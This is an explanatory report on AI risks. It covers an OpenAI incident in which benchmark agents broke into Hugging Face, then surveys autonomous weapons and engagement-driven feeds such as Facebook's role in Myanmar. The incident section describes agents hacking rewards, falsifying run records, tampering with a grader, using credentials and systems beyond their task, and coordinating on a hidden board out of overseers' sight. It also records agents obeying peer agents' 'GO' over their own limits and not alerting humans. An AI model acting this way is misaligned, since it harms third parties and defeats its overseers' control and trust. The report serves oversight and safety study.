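On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion, and had seen one of OpenAI's internal addresses while investigating it. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It made its involvement public on 21 July.

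### Why the agents attacked

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. An agent that submitted this answer would have passed OpenAI's version of the test. An impossible task therefore explains why an agent would cheat, but not what these agents did after they had found a way to cheat that worked.

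The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Some had also read the benchmark's published paper, which describes a check on how an agent got its answer. They concluded that a grader would read the records of their runs and disqualify them, but OpenAI had never included this check.

The agents therefore put most of their effort into making a stolen answer look legitimate. Some tried to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one. Others tried to falsify the records of their own runs or interfere with the grader. The agents hoped that Hugging Face would hold records of earlier test runs, or even the grader's code, so they could learn how the grader worked.

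Wijk and colleagues had AI software classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting computers or credentials for general use | 66 |
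| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and the search for solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the right answer. Fear of the grader explains why they continued, whereas the search for solutions does not. The two motives also overlapped, since a record of another agent's attempt might both contain a solution and show how the grader had judged the attempt.

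This was reward hacking, but the agents were trying to satisfy a rule that was not in force. If they had known how lax the grader was, they could have cheated quietly and stopped. They behaved much worse because they expected a strict check that they could not pass honestly. METR's warning about penalising detected cheating also applies here.

OpenAI also gave some of the agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use, to measure their maximum capabilities. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to take part in the board, as the competing-hazards model predicts for agents that rarely give up.

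Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to set the time on a post on a mock social media site. The site had no control for this, so the agent took over the computer running its browser and changed the time that way. Both earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI thinks the messaging habit came from its training for teamwork, in which agents share work through an official tool. The timing fits, but OpenAI has not reported training the same model without teamwork to see whether the messaging disappeared.

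### How goals passed from one agent to another

About ten hours after the main board opened, the agent that had started it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task but a much larger budget. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the new agent.

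Other agents also specialised in searching for credentials, looking for security flaws or organising the rest. They called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". They adopted words such as "hold", "go" and "veto" to avoid getting in each other's way, but the system often broke down. Agents ignored requests to pause and disrupted one another's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before taking their silence as consent.

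Another agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" because its task did not cover Hugging Face. A peer agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. The peer had no authority to approve this, but the first agent treated its message as if it had come from someone in charge.

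Agents also gave up their own chances of passing. Some of the group's experiments were likely to crash an agent's run or make its task unwinnable, so coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but then decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm whether it went through with the experiment. In an earlier case, an agent volunteered for a risky test and never reported back. Other agents waited, then posted warnings not to repeat the test.

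Some agents called this altruism, but the sacrifice was often smaller than the word implies. The agent that wanted to postpone had already seen the stolen answer and expected to fail because of it, so it placed little value on its remaining run. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate. One researcher told the investigators that this training could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but testing that explanation was outside the investigators' remit.

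Not every agent went along. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent proposed on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the plan. So agents could talk each other out of harmful actions as well as encourage them, although both of these agents were working from a computer that the group had broken into.

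The agents' objections rarely changed what they did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting the problem was not their task or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which only agents read. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people.

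### Limits of the independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not study the messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's cluster, the company's safeguards or its response. The evidence on those matters comes from OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication or try to confirm.

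They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to cover about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On their final visit, OpenAI gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. They believe these cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board in the main week. They could not run the research model themselves to see how it would behave under other conditions.

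Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to review them. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless-looking description, the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the reviewers had misled them on purpose. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, though all the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests.

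The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives depend on classification by the AI reviewers. They are less certain than the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which come largely from text searches that people can check.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators write that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. Neither account includes the exact prompt, an omission that *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out in OpenAI's report. The prompt's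 wording matters because the agents' instructions were part of the reason they treated the grader as a threat.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

People at OpenAI saw warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call responders still advised that the run did not have to stop.

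When the store failed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or how much it mattered. They treated the failure as a break-in to one service, closed the known gaps and let testing resume. The company had most of the facts by early July, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have them all. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

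Several safeguards were also not running. OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking requests, as developers usually do for such tests. But the agents also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its products, and the second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI was also not running the monitors that read agents' chains of thought, though it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify than turning off the filters, since a monitor can alert people without changing what the agent can do.

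According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate what the July monitors could have done, because OpenAI has since used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff understood an alert but let the run continue.

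OpenAI also built a new test to measure how much its usual product settings would have helped. The company found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The technical report describes experiments of this kind as preliminary. If the result holds, much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI ran the models, and the same models would be far less dangerous in an ordinary product. Even a hundredfold reduction would not fully protect a company running tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent that gets out can show the others how to escape.

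### OpenAI's response

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the model's files into restricted storage. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

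OpenAI also paused development because it had decided that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own safety policy required a pause. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack. A separate model from the same family took part in the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

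OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them.

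Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The run was still on hold when the company published its findings eight days later. OpenAI said it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked.

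## Drones and other weapons that select their own targets

Most weapon software is far simpler than a language model, but it leaves people much less time to intervene, and nobody can undo a strike. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their agents after a security alert on 19 July 2026, while the crew of an air-defence missile battery may have one minute to intervene.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition excludes a drone that homes in on a target its pilot has marked, although manufacturers often call such drones autonomous too. Governments don't all use the same definition. Tan writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous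 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the US military's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of an agreed definition.

### From detection to strike

A strike has five stages, whether people or machines carry them out:

1. **Detect.** A camera, radar or other sensor picks out an object.
2. **Classify.** Someone or something works out what the object is, such as a tank, a bus or an incoming missile.
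3. **Select.** The object becomes the target, in preference to others or to none.
4. **Approve.** Someone with authority permits the attack.
5. **Engage.** The weapon flies to the target and strikes it.

For decades, machines have done much of the work of detecting and engaging targets. The dispute is over the steps between those two, especially what happens when the person responsible does nothing.

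| Person's role | If the person does nothing | If the radio link fails before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike | No strike | No strike |
| Can only veto | The strike goes ahead | The strike goes ahead, unless designers made the weapon hold fire |
| Absent after launch | The strike goes ahead | No difference |

Military writers call these arrangements having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. When a veto replaces approval, the same person may sit at the same screen, but a strike now goes ahead if that person is too distracted or confused to act. The operator also needs enough time to use the veto. An operator who takes ten seconds to recognise a mistake cannot stop a weapon that fires after five.

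### Why jamming moves decisions on board

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and sends steering commands back by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Hills and buildings can also block them as the drone descends, so pilots often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, when they most need it to steer onto the target.

Armies in Ukraine have responded to radio jamming partly by connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect. The cable keeps a person in control but adds weight and can snag or break. The alternative is for software on the drone to take over the functions that jamming disrupts. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and the software tracks that part of the image until impact. Other software compares the ground below with stored pictures so that the drone can navigate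 without satellite signals. A drone with both could operate without a pilot if it could also choose its own targets.

The military advantage is large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs on average fewer than two drones for each hit, down from about seven. These figures are rough estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and they measure how often drones reach the target somebody chose, not whether that target was lawful. Bondar found that people in Ukraine still made the decision to attack.

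Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 could search for and select targets with an on-board computer. The agency had examined captured drones. This can reveal a drone's parts and software, but it is much harder to learn from wreckage how often the software selected a target in combat, or whether it selected correctly. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, which could have affected the agency's description.

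Armies have also used AI-assisted weapons in Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, generally with a person still involved. Failures are easier to document in tests than in combat. In combat, the drone destroys itself on impact and the enemy holds the ground where it fell, so an army may never learn why it went astray. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy trial off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In an earlier trial, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. Ordinary faults in navigation and software caused both accidents.

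### Four ways to lose control

The simplest way to lose control of a weapon is to lose the communications link between it and its operator. Its designers must decide in advance whether it will then land, return, continue to a target already marked, or look for another. If it continues and a school bus pulls up beside the target, nobody can call it back, even though the weapon is working as designed.

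The software can also misidentify targets, and the share of its targets that are wrong depends heavily on where the army uses it. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for two areas where these shares are very different. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 45 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets are wrong. In an area where 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software will flag 810 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones.

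Human review would catch many of these errors if operators examined each target independently, but an operator who has seen the software get most cases right may begin to approve its choices by habit. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and described its systems as tools to help analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, having a person approve every strike did little to catch mistakes.

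Autonomous weapons on opposing sides can also react to each other. For example, one side's automatic defence might treat a manoeuvre by the other side's drone as an attack and fire, and the other side's software might fire back. The result may be an exchange that no commander chose, even if each system does what its own commanders wanted in the situation they had imagined.

All four of these failures can occur even if the machine has no goals of its own. A program that matches camera images to the shape of a tank does not plan and has no reason to resist being switched off. Accidents with such weapons are therefore weak evidence for or against the disputed theory of instrumental goals.

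### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented deaths come from the Patriot, an old American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and can fire either automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British military inquiry, the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew knew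 less about the air traffic than they should have. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died.

The crew had approved the strike, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. The inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

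On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander told the crew to ready the launchers and had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge thought the system was at the approval level in the table above, but it was at the veto level.

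In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared the deaths with the Patriots' wider record. The Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions past as many as 60 Patriot units, so the computers had perhaps millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error was therefore likely, as it is with AI agents that companies run many thousands of times.

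### Libya and the simulated drone

Two other cases appear in many accounts of killer robots, and neither establishes what people often cite it for.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that, during fighting there in 2020, drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area before it attacks. According to the panel, users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

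The panel described what the weapons could do, but it did not show that a Kargu-2 selected its own targets in any particular attack or identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed. News reports nevertheless soon presented this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed a person. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, but that statement protects the company's reputation, so it doesn't settle the question either. The case is good evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield by 2020, but it provides little evidence of how anyone used them.

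At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment as if it were a real simulation. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes forbade a strike, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders. After the story spread, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

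The thought experiment is sound, and it combines reward hacking with a reason to resist being stopped. But a real drone would need the ability to plan, a model of its operator's role and training that rewarded strikes in this way, none of which target-tracking software has. Experiments with language models are much better evidence for this kind of behaviour because they actually took place.

### Whether weapons could escalate a war

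In *Army of None*, Scharre worries most about opposing forces both using fast autonomous weapons. Each side has a reason to hand decisions to its machines, because the slower side loses. Each also keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two systems will interact. An accident or misreading could then start fighting that escalates before leaders understand it. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the sudden US stock market crash that automated trading helped to cause in 2010. No one has the authority to pause a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

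A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose each side answers an attack with r times as much force. After n replies, the force is

Fₙ = F₀ × rⁿ,

where F₀ is the size of the first attack. If leaders need ten minutes to intervene and machines reply every 20 seconds, there is time for 30 replies. If a person spends five minutes approving each reply, there is time for two.

| Size of each reply | Force after 30 machine replies | Force after 2 human-approved replies |
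|---|---|---|
| 20% weaker than the attack | 0.001 × the first attack | 0.64 × the first attack |
| Equal to the attack | 1 × the first attack | 1 × the first attack |
| 20% stronger than the attack | 237 × the first attack | 1.44 × the first attack |

Automated weapons can escalate a fight quickly if they answer each attack with slightly too much force. If they always answered with less force than they received, they would end the exchange sooner than people would. An army might not know which way its software will respond to an opponent it has never faced.

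The worst row of the table is probably exaggerated. Electronic trades take a fraction of a second, but missiles and drones often take minutes or hours to reach their targets. Each side also has a limited number of weapons within range. Many automatic systems fire only at incoming missiles, which does not harm the other side's people. Scharre's argument is strongest where forces already operate close together, as ships and drones do in disputed waters, and for cyberattacks, which need no flight time.

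There is little evidence either way. In a war game that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was only one game, and the players had to imagine how the machines would behave. In a real incident in Iraq, the day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The jet's warning system reported a threat, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt and the exchange went no further, but both parties were on the same side and a human had decided to fire.

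### Whether automation spares civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons point to how badly people behave in war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that a machine need not fire to save itself because it is expendable, so it can wait to confirm a target when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge. At a UN preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that autonomous weapons had great advantages and could do less harm, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

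People also make targeting errors. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made every decision in that strike. An official review blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

However, the Kabul strike does not show that software would have done better. The crew correctly identified a car but were wrong about who was driving it and what he was loading into it, and image recognition is weakest at such questions. To test Arkin's claim properly, researchers would have to compare people and machines on the same targets, with the same information and time. Armies rarely collect such data in war, and they release it even more rarely.

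The ICRC replies that in today's most technologically advanced conflicts, civilians have suffered "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" despite promises of precision. This is a fair response to the promises but not a controlled comparison, because those wars might have been worse with older weapons. It does draw attention to total harm, which accuracy figures don't measure because they leave out the number of strikes. If automation halves the harm per strike but makes strikes so cheap that an army carries out three times as many, total harm to civilians rises by 50 per cent.

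The case for automating weapons is strongest in defence against objects. A Patriot system that stops a ballistic missile protects people who could not protect themselves, and no human crew could aim the interceptor by hand. The case is weakest for attacks on people, where a lawful decision may depend on whether someone is wounded, trying to surrender or carrying a tool that looks like a rifle.

### The rules in late 2026

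The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

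The government is now rewriting it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expected that the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command and not with outside regulators (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The Pentagon has meanwhile set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous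 Warfare Command*, 2026).

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In July 2026 a group of government experts had a detailed draft. It required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it listed practical measures for human control, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

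In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapons, but it was weaker than the draft (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). American and Russian diplomats had pressed for deletions on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. They succeeded in removing a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Xinhua summary adds that the requirements for predictable and reliable operation were also removed. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's chair defended the text as a "monumental result" because it still contained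 a shared definition and a requirement for human judgement and control.

The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night in Geneva. At about two in the morning, the proposal was that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, states would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

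The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Those states could negotiate one elsewhere without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

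### What human control would require

Many governments and campaigners want a rule that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, and the disagreement is largely about when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked states whether control could be indirect, for instance exercised before the system selects and engages a target.

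The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would allow others within strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would exclude a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus may become a lawful target while they are using it, but a weapon launched then could strike an hour later, after the passengers have returned.

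By this standard, an operator's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A commander who sends a weapon against warships for ten minutes, in waters with no other traffic, knows fairly well what it will hit, even if no one approves the individual strikes. An operator who approves killing a stranger after looking at a screen for 20 seconds may not know who will be hit. Approval amounts to control only if the operator has information that did not come from the software, enough time to question the software's output, and a way to stop the strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a way to stop the strike, but lacked the independent information and the time.

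Other governments read the words more loosely. Turkey holds that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form it takes. Under that reading, a state could claim to meet the requirement with any of the three arrangements in the table at the start of this section, including the one in which nobody is watching.

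## Chatbots and recommendation systems

A recommendation system chooses which posts or videos to show people, and a chatbot writes replies to their messages. Both do harm only through people who believe or act on what they see. Although readers can ignore this content, it can still cause widespread harm because one ranking rule or model can serve hundreds of millions of people. Its owner adjusts it based on how they react, and each change reaches all of them within days, along with the customers of any company that has built a product on the same model.

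A company can easily miss a serious harm when its chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. If a change to a chatbot with 500 million users badly affects one user in 10,000, it affects 50,000 people. A company that first tried the change on 10,000 users would expect to see one such case, and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

### How a feed learns what to show

A social media feed typically works in a cycle of four steps:

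1. **Predict.** For each post it could show, the system estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it.
2. **Rank.** It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total at the top.
3. **Observe.** It records what the user does.
4. **Retrain.** An automatic procedure uses these records to improve the predictions, and the cycle starts again.

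The company sets the weights used to rank posts, but no employee chooses which posts each user sees. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook began in 2017 to give emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The invented figures below illustrate how such a weight can affect the ranking.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
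| Cooking class | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Rumour about a minority | 4% | 6% | 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34 |

The rumour ranks first, although slightly fewer people would react to it. Engagement is a proxy objective under which disgust counts as interest. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes an internal Facebook memo from 2019 acknowledging that a comment expressing hatred of a post could help the post spread.

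Publishers also adapt to how a platform ranks content. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news media. In 2016, Facebook began paying publishers there according to the clicks and views their articles received. By 2017, only two of the top ten sites belonged to legitimate news media, and by 2018 none did, according to research by Victoire Rio that Amnesty International cites. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and many repeated rumours about Muslims because those rumours earned money.

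### Myanmar

Harari's main example of an algorithm causing unintended harm is the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. According to the summary of *Nexus* in Taipei Times (2024), Facebook set its algorithms to maximise engagement, which led them to promote hateful propaganda. Harari contrasts two Buddhist monks. Wirathu preached against Muslims, while Vithuddha sheltered more than 800 of them and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that in the contest for attention between such people, "the algorithms were the kingmakers" (quoted in Monday Morning Memo). He adds that they could have recommended sermons on compassion but "decided to spread" conspiracy theories.

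The violence peaked after a Rohingya armed group launched attacks on 25 August 2017. Within hours the army began operations that covered hundreds of villages. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, and it considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

The mission concluded that the army had planned the operations. Troops had begun arriving in large numbers in early August, before the attacks that supposedly provoked the operations. The army had used the same tactics against the Rohingya on a smaller scale in 2016. It had also burned villages and killed civilians from other minorities, under a counterinsurgency policy that dates from the 1960s, long before Facebook existed. The mission recommended that prosecutors investigate senior commanders for genocide.

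The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar was less definite about Facebook's role than many later accounts imply. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. In its report that year, the mission called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective. But it did not settle how far posts had led to violence, and wrote that this question "must be independently and thoroughly examined".

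Facebook commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on interviews with Facebook employees and about 60 other people, and blamed a "minority of users" for inciting violence. It warned that overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses could divert attention from the government and the army. Writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted that the company had not been "doing enough" before 2018. Opinio Juris called the assessment "anodyne" in the headline of *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

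Neither the UN mission nor BSR examined Facebook's ranking system, so neither tested Harari's claim. Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which is the research needed to test the claim.

The best evidence about the algorithms came later, from activists and leaked company documents that Amnesty International collected. In 2014, after riots in the city of Mandalay, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for users to post under hateful content. According to an activist involved, the ranking system counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people. In 2020 the company found that more than 70 per cent of the views of one Wirathu video had come from its automatic suggestions,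 although it had banned him two years earlier. In company experiments, hate and misinformation also fell when engineers stopped the ranking system from using predictions of what users would share.

This is good evidence that the ranking system amplified hatred. It does not show how much less hatred people would have seen in 2017 without the system, because the viewing figures date from three years after the violence and the company's experiments were not specific to Myanmar.

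Much of the material came from people who spread it deliberately. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analysed 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that the Mechanism found the army had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya. Rio found that pages apparently linked to the army and to nationalist monks used clickbait headlines and appeals for shares to gain more reach from the ranking system.

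The army wrote propaganda, Facebook's system spread it, and the army then attacked. The algorithm probably had the most effect on civilians. In some villages, civilians joined in the looting, burning and killing, and wider public support may have made the operations easier. Soldiers were following orders, and no evidence suggests that a different feed would have stopped them. Nobody has measured how much the algorithms contributed to the outcome, so calling them kingmakers goes beyond the evidence, though Harari is right that no employee chose to promote Wirathu.

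### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Harari's argument also assumes that what a feed shows people changes what they think. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested this during the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some of the study's more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. After three months, this group's political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of users who kept the usual ranking.

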